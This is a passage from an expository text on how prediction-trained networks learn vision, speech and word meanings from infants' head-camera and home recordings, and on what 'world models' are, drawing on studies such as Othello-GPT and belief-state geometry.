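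The training data came from BabyView, 868 hours of video from cameras that 34 children wore on their heads, mostly between the ages of five months and three years. At ten waking hours a day, this is a little under three months of experience. Another version of the model was trained on 132 hours from a single child aged 9 to 30 months, or about 13 waking days.

The network, called the Zero-shot World Model, works on pairs of frames between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. A grid divides each frame into 1,024 small square patches. The network receives the whole first frame and 10 per cent of the second, about 102 patches chosen at random, and has to fill in the rest. Training reduces

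loss = average of (f₂ − Ψ(f₁, p))² over the hidden patches

where f₁ and f₂ are the two frames, p is the set of revealed patches and Ψ is the network's prediction of the whole second frame.

Suppose a ball rolls across a striped rug while the camera stays still. The revealed patches cover too little of the second frame to show what the ball and the rug look like, so the network has to take their appearance from the first frame. But the first frame doesn't show how far anything has moved. One revealed patch containing part of the ball shows where the ball has gone, and a few patches of unmoved rug show that the camera hasn't turned. The easiest way to lower the loss is therefore to get appearance from the first frame and movement from the revealed patches, even though the network is never explicitly trained to separate the two.

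Aw and colleagues checked this by revealing different numbers of patches in 100 video clips and measuring the error only on patches they never revealed. Revealing 1 per cent of the second frame, or ten patches, reduced the error by 65 per cent compared with revealing none, so a few patches give the network most of the information it needs about the movement. Revealing 10 per cent reduced the error by 90 per cent.

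### Reading out knowledge by nudging the input

A network that fills in frames doesn't directly output the distance of a chair or the outline of a cup. The usual solution is to train a small readout on labelled examples, such as pictures with the outlines already drawn. A baby has no such examples. Aw and colleagues instead change the input slightly, run the network again and compare the two predictions. They call this "zero-shot", meaning the network does the task without being given any examples of it.

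To find out where a point on a cat's ear has gone by the second frame, they paint a small white dot on the ear in a copy of the first frame. They then run the network on the original and on the copy, with the same revealed patches both times. The two predicted frames should be almost identical, except that one has a dot wherever the ear is now. So

movement = (place where Ψ(f₁ with dot, p) and Ψ(f₁, p) differ most) − (place of the dot)

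If the dot was at pixel 100 across and 80 down, and the biggest difference is at 112 across and 80 down, the ear has moved 12 pixels to the right.

For depth, the two frames are the views from a left and a right camera. Near things shift more between the two views than distant things, as you can see by closing one eye and then the other. The same dot method measures how far each point shifts, and the one that shifts less is farther away.

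To outline an object such as a cup, the researchers pick a patch on it and place that patch 25 to 35 pixels away in the second frame. The network fills in the rest of the frame, with the rest of the cup moved too. The dot method then shows which points moved, and those points make up the cup. The researchers repeat this in eight directions and combine the results. They also show the network the corners of the picture unmoved, because otherwise it might shift the whole scene as if the camera had turned. A baby wouldn't need the corners, since she can tell whether her own head is moving.

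In the simple physics task, the network receives a picture of a hand and one or two objects on a table, plus the hand's position a moment later, and has to predict what happens to the objects. The 100 pairs of pictures cover five cases: an object moves as a whole, an object falls when it loses its support, an object moves with the one beneath it, a pushed object pushes another, and an object that nothing touches stays where it is. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second picture than to the first.

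### What the network learned

The version with 170 million weights, trained on all 34 children, placed 62 per cent of tracked points correctly, averaged over several thresholds for correctness. Three leading systems trained on labelled movements scored between 58 and 63 per cent when they also received only two frames. One of them reached 75 per cent when it could use the whole video. In the depth test, the network chose the farther of two points 94 per cent of the time. People who see only one of the two pictures get about 85 per cent. A supervised system that uses both views, as the network does, is a fairer comparison, and it made no mistakes.

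The next-frame predictor's outlines of objects overlapped with the correct ones by 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match. The best supervised system scored 0.62. DINOv3, which learns by giving consistent descriptions to different views of one image, scored 0.48 after training on the same children's video, and slightly more than 0.50 when given images with four times as many pixels. So predicting the next frame had little or no advantage in finding objects over another kind of self-supervised learning.

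The network got 94 per cent of the physics cases right. V-JEPA 2, the successor to Meta's V-JEPA, got 96 per cent after its usual training on a huge collection of videos, but only 37 per cent after training on BabyView. The test is fairly easy, because the network is given the hand's final position and the time gap is short. It mostly has to predict that things move with the hand that moves them. But predicting that nothing changes would score zero, so the network has learned more than the baby's first rule.

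A network trained on one child's recordings did about as well on most tasks as one trained on recordings of all 34 children. It also did about as well when it received that child's video only once, in order of the child's age, with clips shuffled only within a day or less. This is encouraging because children experience events once and in order, and networks that learn things in sequence often overwrite old skills with new ones. Variety still helps somewhat. A network of the same size trained on about 7,000 hours of varied video tracked 71 per cent of points correctly.

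Depth judgement reached 80 per cent of its eventual improvement after 4.6 per cent of the training (roughly 4 days of waking time), simple physics after 8.7 per cent (8 days), point tracking after 17 per cent (17 days) and object outlining after about 70 per cent (66 days). This order can't fairly be compared with the order in which babies acquire the same abilities, because the depth readout works by tracking points from one view to the other, so depth can't really come before tracking. A rough tracker can pass the depth test, which only requires judging which of two points shifted more. Aw and colleagues also warn that the order partly reflects how hard each test is.

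The recordings also start late, at about five months. By then babies can already see depth with two eyes and, if the drawbridge experiment is right, expect a hidden box to stop a screen. Younger babies see less sharply and move around less. The network's results show what can be learned from an older baby's view, which may be easier or harder to learn from than a newborn's.

The researchers compared the network with the brain by fitting a simple readout from the network's activity to recordings of the visual cortex in people and macaques looking at pictures. The match was about as good as the noise in the recordings allows. Early layers matched early visual areas, and later layers matched later areas. During training, the match with the earliest area became good first.

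This evidence is weaker than it sounds. In the higher visual areas the network scored 0.97, where 1 is the limit set by noise, but V-JEPA 2 trained on the same children's video scored 0.96. Every network in the comparison showed the same correspondence between layers and areas. A more distinctive result is that V-JEPA 2's match in those areas fell by about 10 per cent when children's video replaced its usual training videos, while the Zero-shot World Model's fell by about 2 per cent. The recordings also come from mature brains. A comparison with scans of infants, like those O'Doherty and colleagues made at two months, would be better evidence about development.

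### Which parts of the design mattered

The network differs from earlier ones in both its lopsided mask and its readout, so Aw and colleagues varied each separately. They trained two more networks of the same size on the same video. One received 10 per cent of each frame, and the other received 55 per cent of each frame, the same total as the standard network, which receives 100 per cent of one frame and 10 per cent of the other. They also replaced the nudging method with an ordinary readout, which finds the description most similar to the network's description of a given patch, either in the second frame or elsewhere in the same picture.

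| Part of the frames received in training | Readout | Points tracked correctly | Overlap of object outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the first, 10% of the second | Nudging | 62% | 0.50 |
| All of the first, 10% of the second | Matching | 53% | 0.42 |
| 10% of both | Nudging | 54% | 0.48 |
| 10% of both | Matching | 34% | 0.38 |
| 55% of both | Nudging | 48% | 0.21 |
| 55% of both | Matching | 13% | 0.16 |

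The network that received 55 per cent of both frames did worst, although it got the same amount of information as the standard one. With half of the second frame visible, it can fill many gaps from neighbouring patches, which reduces the need to work out where things have moved. Information about movement is then spread over hundreds of patches, so shifting one of them has little effect. Both symmetric networks were also much worse at judging depth, getting between 72 and 74 per cent of judgements right with the nudging readout, compared with 94 per cent for the standard network.

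The standard network scored about nine points lower on tracking with the ordinary readout. That loss is significant but smaller than the loss the mask can cause, and nudging worked surprisingly well on the badly trained networks. The outlines of objects barely depended on which frame was masked, as long as most of the second frame was hidden.

### What two frames cannot teach

The Zero-shot World Model receives two frames less than half a second apart and has no memory of anything earlier, so it can't keep track of an object that stays hidden for longer, such as a ball behind a sofa. Aw and colleagues left object permanence out of their tests because, they argue, it mostly tests memory. This is fair for a test of physics, but object permanence is the best-known thing that infants learn about objects, and these results provide no evidence about it.

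The network is also trained with squared error to make a single prediction, so its output blurs whenever the future is uncertain, like the grey guess about the leaf. The blur gets worse the further ahead a network predicts. In a small trial with 12 scenes, the network predicted that a heavy object would push a light one away and that a light one would come to rest against a heavy one. The real outcome depends on the moving object's speed, which the picture doesn't show, and a network that gives only one answer can't represent that uncertainty.

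It also learns no names or categories. It can pick out a cup as something that moves in one piece, but it doesn't recognize that cup and the one in the cupboard as the same kind of thing.

### Learning speech one day at a time

Predictors learned about movement and objects from a single pass through a child's video, but one pass was far from enough for speech.

*The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) describes about 1.18 million hours of recordings from 15 American homes with 17 infants. Cameras and microphones ran for 12 to 14 hours a day, for a median of 944 days. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) took eight of these children and trained a separate network, from random weights, on the speech around each one. That speech came to between 1,900 and 6,600 hours per child, or 6 to 27 million words.

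Each network has two main parts. The encoder cuts the sound into slices of 20 milliseconds and gives each slice one of 512 labels. It learns by predicting the labels of slices whose sound is mostly hidden. Nobody decides in advance what the labels stand for. The decoder receives the series of labels, with repeats merged into one unit, and learns to predict the next unit from the ones before. A word that lasts 400 milliseconds covers 20 slices, so to predict it the decoder has to predict a string of units correctly.

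This is a finer-grained version of the task faced by the eight-month-olds who heard "bidaku" and "golabu". Räsänen explains that such a task should lead to knowledge of language because knowing which speech sounds exist and which tend to follow each other helps to predict the next bit of sound, and knowing the words helps even more.

The networks went through each child's speech in the order it occurred. A simulated day contained two hours of speech for a young baby, rising to eight hours at 14 months. At a typical rate of about 3,500 words an hour, eight hours a day is roughly 840,000 words a month, fairly close to Cusack and colleagues' estimate of a million. After each simulated week, the researchers tested the network on the following week's speech.

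The network learned hardly any words when it heard each day's speech only once, and it still struggled with five exposures a day. Raviv and colleagues then added replay, so that at the end of each day the network also went over speech sampled from earlier days, with recent days more likely to be chosen. It learned well with 25 to 30 exposures a day in total, and further replay added little.

Raviv and colleagues compare this replay to sleep, when the brain reactivates recent experiences and seems to stabilise the memories. Sleep also appears to help infants generalise the meanings of new words. But replay may have helped largely by simply giving a slow-learning network more practice. The encoder needed about 100,000 small weight updates, one per batch of speech, to settle. If 25 exposures a day produce 100,000 updates by a certain age, one exposure a day with the same batch size produces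 only 4,000, which may be why one exposure failed. The researchers also found that the networks learned words sooner when they updated their weights more often on the same speech.

Vision may need less repetition because every pair of frames contains hundreds of hidden patches to predict, and things move in nearly all of them. A particular word comes up much more rarely. Frequency had the same effect in the two-weight chain, where the rarer circuits developed later.

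This much replay would also be hard to fit into a real night. If a child hears eight hours of speech in a day, hearing it all 25 times would take another 192 hours. The brain would have to replay the speech many times faster than the child heard it, or learn much more from each repetition than a network does.

With replay, the networks learned labels for 36 to 38 of the 39 English phonemes in the count used here, mostly by 12 to 15 months of simulated age. A phoneme is a sound that can distinguish one word from another, like the *b* in "bat" and the *p* in "pat". The network of a child the researchers call Coral missed only the sound in the middle of "measure", which was too rare in her home. A word counted as learned once the network had correctly predicted its sounds at least 15 times. By two years, Coral's network had learned thousands of words, including nearly all of the 649 on a standard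 checklist for parents.

The network needed most of the recordings to reach this result. With 10 per cent of each day's speech, it learned none of the words on the checklist, and with 30 per cent it learned 80. With 70 per cent it learned about nine tenths as many as with all of it. Reducing the speech hurt learning more for the other words in the home, most of which were rarer than the checklist words. With half of the speech, the network learned only 19 per cent of the total vocabulary.

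### How much of the match with the children is built in

The networks also seemed to learn at the same pace as the children. Raviv and colleagues compared the ages at which each child and network had learned 10 per cent of the checklist, 20 per cent and so on, and found an average difference of 22 days. The age at which children knew half of the words varied by up to ten months, and the networks reproduced those differences.

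However, the researchers had set three of each network's parameters from that child's progress. They chose the batch size so that the encoder would settle at about the age when the child understood 50 words, and the amount of replay that made the network's progress best fit the child's. They also held back the decoder's learning until a time based on the age at which the child knew about half of the list. With these settings, we would expect a network to match its child's timing, whatever the reasons for the child's pace. The settings also delay word learning until the network has learned the sounds, so we can conclude little from the order in which it learned them.

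The researchers did not fit the steepness of the learning curve as directly, and the networks matched it only partly, tending to start late and then learn faster than the children. The order in which the networks learned nouns is better evidence, and it agreed well with the order for most of the children.

The home recordings were full of noise and echo, so Raviv and colleagues trained the network on synthetic speech instead. Software transcribed the recordings, and a speech synthesiser read the transcripts aloud in eight female voices, one modelled on the child's mother. If another program couldn't recover the text from a synthetic passage, they generated the passage again or left it out. This process removed the background noise, overlapping speakers and original intonation, which are a large part of what makes speech hard to learn. The transcription software had also already learned English,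 and it turned mumbled speech into clean words before the speech reached the network. The study shows that the words around a child, clearly spoken, are enough for this network to learn from, but it leaves open whether the original sound would be.

A parent who ticks "ball" on the checklist reports that the child understands the word. The network has only learned to predict how the word sounds, and its training included nothing to connect that sound with.

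### Connecting words to things

Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore on and off between 6 and 25 months of age. They published the result in *Science* as *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024). According to MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI* (2024), the recordings covered about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours and contained 600,000 frames with 37,500 utterances.

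The network learned to give a frame and an utterance similar descriptions if they had occurred together and different descriptions if they had not. This task is matching rather than predicting the next moment, but the data still supply the right answers. Matching is hard because the child might be looking at a shape sorter while a parent talks about string. The hope is that people say "ball" often enough while a ball is in view for the network to connect the two. The network learned many of the connections between words and objects in the child's life and could apply them to new pictures of those objects.

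Two years later, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, got a much less encouraging result with far more video. They trained two kinds of network on 863 hours of BabyView. One learned by matching, much like Vong's, with added training on pictures and text separately, and the other learned to write captions. They tested both with about 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and grammar, using only words from the networks' training material. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The matching network scored 53.6 per cent and the captioning network 50.5, so they had learned almost nothing about what the words refer to. The same designs scored 66.5 and 61.9 per cent after training on a similar amount of ordinary captioned pictures.

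The researchers had measured beforehand how well the speech matches the pictures. They used a network trained on web pictures to score the similarity between each utterance and its frame, then shuffled the utterances and scored them again. Their measure is 0 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. It was 0.92 for captioned pictures and 0.01 for the children's video. By this network's scores, the speech around a child matches what the child is looking at hardly better than a random sentence from another moment.

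To test whether a loose fit between words and pictures explains the failure, they shuffled some of the captions so that pictures had the wrong ones. The matching network still scored 65.9 per cent with a quarter of the captions shuffled and 61.2 per cent with three quarters shuffled, and fell to chance only when all of them were. The captioning network fell to chance with three quarters shuffled. So a loose fit does harm, but a matching network can still learn when only one caption in four is right. The speech and video in the children's recordings must fit even less well than that, or fit in ways this kind of network can't use. For example, parents often talk about what has just happened or is about to happen, but the networks compared each utterance only with pictures from the same moment.

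It is unclear how to reconcile this with the 2024 result. Lin and colleagues note that questions remain about how robust and general that network's learning was. Their own tests included rare words, sentences and cartoon pictures, which probably explains part of the difference. They don't conclude that the recordings are insufficient, because children do learn from such input. They suggest that the networks can't do things that children can, such as follow a speaker's gaze or pointing finger, remember what was in view a little earlier, and see what their own actions do.

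The same recordings did support prediction within language. A network trained only to fill in missing words in the transcripts scored 72.4 per cent on tests of grammar and word meaning, where chance is again 50. Adding the pictures lowered the score to 71.4.

### What the researchers had to build in

The successful networks started with no knowledge of objects or words, but their designers gave them more than a prediction objective. The Zero-shot World Model needed a mask that hides most of one frame and none of the other, and a readout program for each task. The speech networks needed dozens of repetitions a day and a decoder that waited for the encoder.

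Psychologists who call something innate may mean content, such as the knowledge that objects are solid, or learning machinery, such as the wiring plan and the learning rule, which Byrnes also attributes to the genes. Spelke's core knowledge is inborn content. Aw and colleagues group their network with inborn machinery and call this architectural nativism, an idea they trace to *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), by Jeffrey Elman and five colleagues. Such machinery can be specified briefly, as in the one-sentence instruction "Show all of the first frame and a tenth of the second." The network learns its 170 million weights from the video.

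The distinction is least clear for the readout programs. The program for outlining objects assumes that points which move together belong to one object, which is close to one of Spelke's principles. A nativist could say that Aw and colleagues have put the concept of an object into the readout and left the network to learn the details. They would answer that the program is an instruction and contains no examples, and that the network still had to learn which points in a real kitchen move together. Both descriptions seem right to me, and the disagreement is partly about what counts as knowledge. The ordinary matching readout has the same problem, since it assumes that the parts of an object have similar descriptions.

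Some of this machinery is more plausible in babies than the rest. Brains do replay recent experience, though probably fewer than 24 times a night. Räsänen compares masking to eye movements, because an infant samples a scene one glance at a time and can predict what the next glance will show. A baby who remembers a room and glimpses one corner is in roughly the position of a network with one full frame and a few patches of the next. The readout programs have no such parallel yet. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have wired them into the brain or that children may learn them, but their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

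## What a world model is, and when prediction produces one

The Zero-shot World Model can use the next position of a hand to predict where the cup it is holding will go. Researchers use the term "world model" for abilities of very different strength, so the name alone doesn't show how strong this model's abilities are.

### Three things a world model might do

The weakest ability is forecasting, or predicting what comes next from what has happened so far. Someone who watches a street from a window can learn that rain often follows when many people carry umbrellas. A stronger ability is predicting the result of an action. The watcher could forecast rain correctly and still wrongly expect that handing out umbrellas would cause it. The strongest ability is working out what would have happened in a single past event if somebody had acted differently while everything else, including what nobody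 could see, stayed the same.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of a boat in a hidden current. Before the boat sets off, a good model can predict where it will end up on average for each heading. Suppose the boat heads east and the current pushes it further south than predicted. If asked where the boat would have ended up had it headed north in that same current, an ordinary model gives the average for north again, so it ignores what the outcome revealed about the current.

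Some disputes about whether a network has a world model arise because people use the term differently. *MetaOthello* (2026) notes that people who study the insides of networks usually mean a representation that can be used to reconstruct the hidden state. In reinforcement learning, the term usually means an explicit model that predicts the next state. A network could have the first without a correct version of the second because, as Vakalis points out, a state can contain a variable that the network updates incorrectly.

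A learner can use its predictions to work out the results of actions under two conditions. Whoever chose the actions in the data must not have relied on anything relevant that the learner can't see, and the data must cover the actions in question. The umbrella example fails the first condition, because people carry umbrellas after seeing a weather forecast that the watcher hasn't seen. A baby who waves her arm more or less at random gets good data about what moving it does.

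No such conditions are enough to answer the boat question. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that data about what happened cannot answer it without a further assumption, because each event shows the result of only one action. Suppose a hidden disturbance U is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and one action gives the outcome U. The alternative action would also have given U in one possible world, but 1 − U in another. Both worlds produce the same data, since each action's outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. But if the first action gave 0.2, the alternative would have given 0.2 in one world and 0.8 in the other.

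Predicting outcomes accurately doesn't determine what would have happened under a different action, even with more data or a larger network. A model that generates the full range of possible outcomes has the same limitation. It can infer the hidden noise value behind an observed outcome and reuse that value under another action, but the answer depends on how the noise values are labeled. Relabeling them separately for each action can change that answer without changing any prediction about the data.

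The answer therefore needs an assumption from outside the data. In many physical cases it is reasonable to assume that the action and the disturbance push separately. Then

what would have happened = what did happen + (prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken)

Suppose the model predicts that the boat will go 10 metres in whichever direction it heads. It heads east and ends up 10 metres east and 3 metres south. To estimate where it would have ended up if it had headed north, the rule adds the same 3-metre southward error to the model's prediction, which gives 7 metres north. In four simulated environments, the rule raised the share of variation in the true answers that the models explained from 38–46 per cent to 86–96 per cent, without retraining.

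This assumption can fail when objects collide, or when the disturbance scales the action, as when a worn motor delivers only part of the power it should. Ordinary data can't confirm the assumption. A baby faces a similar problem, because she never gets the same moment twice. If she can work out what would have happened had she not let go of the cup, she must either have a similar assumption built in or have learned it from disturbances that lasted through several tries.

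### Why prediction should recover hidden state

Forecasting is the weakest of these abilities, but even forecasting seems to require knowledge of things the learner can't see. In a photograph, a swing at its lowest point looks the same whether it is moving forwards or backwards, but where it goes next depends on the direction. A learner that makes the same prediction in both cases will get at least one wrong, so a perfect predictor has to use earlier information that reveals the direction. If a ball is about to roll out from behind a sofa, it also has to distinguish that sofa from one with nothing behind it.

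A learner often can't be sure which hidden state it is in, so the best it can do is keep a probability for each. These probabilities make up its belief state. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) calls the belief state the sufficient statistic for an optimal predictor, which means that once the learner has the right probabilities, knowing more about the past would not improve its forecast.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) explain this with an endless series of digits that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. The hidden state is the current place in the pattern. A learner that doesn't know its place starts by giving each of the three places a probability of 1/3. After each digit, it multiplies each place's probability by the chance that the place would have produced that digit, moves each probability to the next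 place, and rescales them to add up to 1.

If the first two digits are 0 and 1, the next must be the random one, because no other position in the pattern allows 0 and then 1. If they are 1 and 0, the next digit is equally likely to be the first or the second in the pattern. After either pair, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 if the pair was 0 and 1, and has a one in four chance of being 0 if the pair was 1 and 0.

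Two histories can require the same prediction now but different predictions later. A baby has to remember the difference, since the earlier moment is gone, but a transformer receives the whole sequence at every step, so it could work out the difference only when a prediction depends on it.

The argument shows that a perfect predictor must separate situations that have different futures, but not that it must merge situations that have the same future. A learner with unlimited memory and experience could store every possible history with the right prediction beside it, without having a model of anything. Real learners have to generalise because their memory and experience are limited. A baby, for example, benefits from treating a ball behind a chair as the same sort of situation as a ball behind a sofa.

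### What a nearly perfect predictor can miss

The argument has a gap because real predictors are never perfect. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that in a world with a limited number of states and fixed rules, a model that always predicts exactly which next steps are possible has recovered all the rules. But they also show that a model that is nearly always right may have recovered none of them.

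Their example is a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board. But if the grid has 1,000 rows, the columns are rarely full, and the program's move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions. For most of the game, the number of discs in each column doesn't affect which moves are legal.

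A baby's data could have the same weakness. If balls that roll behind the sofa mostly stay there until an adult fetches them hours later, remembering where they went reduces prediction error very little. Vakalis's networks showed this effect in an experiment, failing to keep a statistic that would have reduced their loss by about 0.3 per cent. How much a predictor learns about hidden state therefore depends on how often that state affects its data and how accurate its predictions have to be.

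### When the best predictor has to recover the true variables

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that for one kind of world and one kind of learner, the best possible solution contains that world's true variables. The proofs were checked with the proof assistant Lean, assuming some standard background results.

The world has N hidden variables, written z. In a simple case, these could be how far to the right a ball is and how high it is. An unknown process, such as a camera, turns them into a picture, and may scramble them badly. The theorem makes these assumptions:

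- The variables are independent, and each one changes without regard to the others.
- The overall distribution of each variable stays the same over time.
- Each variable changes by a fixed rule plus random noise that doesn't depend on its current value.
- Each variable has a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the rule is a straight line.

Together these give the change from one moment to the next as

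z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is the correlation between the two moments. With ρ = 0.9, each variable keeps 0.9 of its value and receives noise of size 0.44.

The learner is LeJEPA, a joint-embedding architecture that Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025. Its encoder turns each picture into N numbers. Write h(z) for these numbers, so that h covers the whole path from the true variables through the camera and the encoder. Training minimises

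E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖²

on condition that h(z) also has the shape of a round Gaussian cloud, which prevents collapse. The learner therefore predicts that its description of the next moment will be the same as its description of this one. This is the baby's first prediction, that nothing will change, applied to descriptions instead of pictures.

Since each number in the description has variance 1, its average squared change is 2 minus twice its correlation from one moment to the next. The learner does best if it finds the features with the highest correlation. The variable z itself has a correlation of ρ. For its square,

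z′² = ρ²z² + 2ρ√(1 − ρ²) · zη + (1 − ρ²)η²

Only the first term carries anything over from z², and its factor is ρ². The other terms are noise as far as z² is concerned. Each further degree of distortion costs another factor of ρ:

| Feature, with ρ = 0.9 | Correlation between moments | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: z | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Quadratic: (z² − 1)/√2 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Cubic: (z³ − 3z)/√6 | 0.729 | 0.542 |

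The product of two different variables is also quadratic, so a feature that multiplies the ball's height by its position also adds 0.38 to the loss. Any feature is a blend of linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts, and its correlation is the average of theirs, weighted by their shares. A feature that is 80 per cent linear and 20 per cent quadratic has a correlation of 0.882, below the 0.9 of a purely linear feature. The loss can therefore reach its minimum of 2(1 − ρ)N only if every feature is entirely linear.

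The condition on the cloud then means that the description must be the true variables, possibly rotated or mirrored, because a round cloud keeps its shape when rotated or mirrored. For example, the network might use two diagonal directions instead of the ball's height and its position to the right. A simple readout can turn these back into height and position, and distances between situations are unchanged, so planning in the learned description works as well as planning with the true variables.

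The guarantee weakens gradually when training doesn't reach the minimum loss. If ρ = 0.9, the cloud has the right size and roundness, and the loss is 0.018 above the minimum, then the total squared error after the best rotation is at most 0.11. In simulations with a known scrambling process, a readout recovered up to 2,048 variables almost perfectly.

### Why the variables have to be Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also proved that within the worlds allowed by their first three assumptions, no other distribution gives this guarantee. For a variable that changes gradually with constant noise, its most predictable feature φ satisfies

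φ″ + (log p)′ · φ′ = −λφ

where p is the variable's distribution and λ is a constant. If that feature is a straight line, φ = az + b, then φ″ is 0 and φ′ is a. This leaves (log p)′ = −λ(z + b/a), so log p is a downward parabola, and a distribution whose logarithm is a downward parabola is Gaussian. For other distributions, the most predictable feature still rises steadily with the variable, but it stretches some parts of the range and squeezes others.

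Many things a baby needs to represent aren't Gaussian. A lamp is on or off, a ball is behind the sofa or not, and a toy in a box is about equally likely to be anywhere in it. The variables also often depend on each other, as when one object pushes another. Klindt and colleagues reply that useful variables often add up many small influences, which tends to make them Gaussian. They describe this as an argument, not evidence.

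Another test used a simulated robot arm with two joints, which the network saw only in pictures. When the joint angles were random Gaussian values that changed as the theorem requires, a simple readout from the network explained 95 per cent of their variation at the higher correlations. When a trained controller moved the arm towards goals, the result depended on the time between the two pictures that the learner compared. The readout explained about 80 per cent of the variation in each joint in the best setting, but almost none of the variation in the second joint when the pictures were only one or two frames apart. The joint angles explained at most 50 per cent of the variation in the network's description, compared with 95 per cent in the Gaussian case. Several of the theorem's assumptions failed at once with the controlled arm, partly because the two joints moved at different speeds,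 so it is unclear which failure mattered most.

When variables change at different speeds, a network can leave out a faster one, because a distorted copy of a slow variable is still easy to predict. Suppose a room variable has a correlation of 0.99 from one moment to the next, and an arm variable has one of 0.9. The square of the room variable has a correlation of 0.98, still higher than the arm's. If a network had two outputs that only had to be uncorrelated, it would do best by outputting the room variable and its square and leaving out the arm. Zhang and colleagues found a similar collapse onto the background.

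The theorem also requires different states of the world to give different pictures, because otherwise an encoder can't undo the scrambling. A picture of a sofa doesn't show whether there is a ball behind it. So the proof covers variables that are mixed up in the input, but not those that are missing from it, as in the argument from the swing and the sofa. The best evidence about missing variables comes from networks that predict sequences.

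### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues used the board game Othello to ask whether a network that predicts the next item in a sequence learns only surface statistics or a model of the process that produces it. Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on disc colours that keep changing.

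Their network, Othello-GPT, was an eight-layer transformer. It received 20 million games, each written only as a list of squares such as D3 and E3, with no rules and no mention of a board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which re-examines this and other results about the internal workings of networks, found that the network's predicted move was legal in 99.94 per cent of positions.

To see whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, which are readouts fitted to a network's internal activity. Nonlinear probes, which are small networks themselves, identified the state of 88 to 98 per cent of squares, while linear probes identified 76 to 79 per cent. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe that is a network might itself work out the board from the list of moves, in which case its success would reveal little about Othello-GPT.

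Li and colleagues got stronger evidence by changing the network's internal activity so that the probe read a different board, for example with one disc flipped. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the changed board but not on the real one. According to *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), this also worked for boards that can never arise in ordinary play. The network can't have memorised the right moves for these boards, because they don't occur in its training games.

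*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda and Lee, 2023) removed most of the doubt about the probes. Linear probes had done badly because they were trained to detect black and white discs. The network instead represents whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, which makes sense because the rules are the same for both players. Linear probes trained on this coding recovered almost the whole board, and adding or subtracting a direction in the network's activity was enough to change its predictions.

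*How High Is 0.6?* added a fairer baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. This baseline gets many squares right from a record of the moves alone. The linear probe had an accuracy of 0.99 and closed 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, so the network does track the colour changes.

These results show that prediction can produce a representation of hidden state that the network uses. It is less clear what else the network can use that representation for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took networks trained on Othello and trained them a little more on new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position. The transformer did this no better than an untrained one, scoring 0.70 against 0.71, though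 some other kinds of network improved a lot.

When the researchers further trained a network to output the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. It had kept "enough of" the board to find the next move. This fits the gap in the argument, since two boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction for the next move. It doesn't contradict the editing experiments, because they test whether a network uses the board to choose a move, while further training tests whether it uses the board to learn something new.

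The AI researcher Andrew Ng concluded from Othello-GPT that language models build world models, and connected this to understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* accepts that the network learned a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves, but argues that calling this a world model does not by itself justify broader claims about what the network understands.

### The geometry of belief

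In Othello, the moves so far determine the board completely, so the network never needs probabilities to represent it. Shai and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the past leaves the hidden state uncertain. They trained a transformer on sequences of the letters A, B and C, generated by a process with three hidden states that the letters only partly reveal. The theory gives the exact belief after any sequence, which consists of a probability for each hidden state. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For this process, the points form a fractal.

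The researchers fitted a linear readout to the network's final layer, which has 64 numbers, and found a flat surface on which the network's activity formed nearly the same fractal. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence and fitted the readout again, the pattern collapsed to the middle of the triangle, so the fitting alone hadn't produced the fractal.

Another experiment used a process with 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The network still represented these beliefs differently, so it had kept more information than it needed to predict the next symbol. The distances between beliefs in the theory explained 95 per cent of the variation in the distances inside the network, while the distances between next-symbol predictions explained only 31 per cent. The extra information was spread over several layers and partly disappeared before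 the last layer, where the network only has to predict the next symbol.

Shai and colleagues used only readouts, so they couldn't tell whether the network relied on the beliefs. Two studies from 2026 tested this by intervening. In one, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues used six publicly available language models not trained on such processes. Each model received up to 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden processes, most of them newly designed, and its predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. Linear readouts then explained between 83 and 99 per cent of the variation in the correct beliefs. The network's predictions stayed about as good when the researchers put the belief they had read out back into it, but became much worse when they put in an unrelated belief.

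The models' final predictions, though, typically matched those of a simple predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. The readouts suggest that the models had better information than they used. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that the models could predict well, so the results don't show how often this happens.

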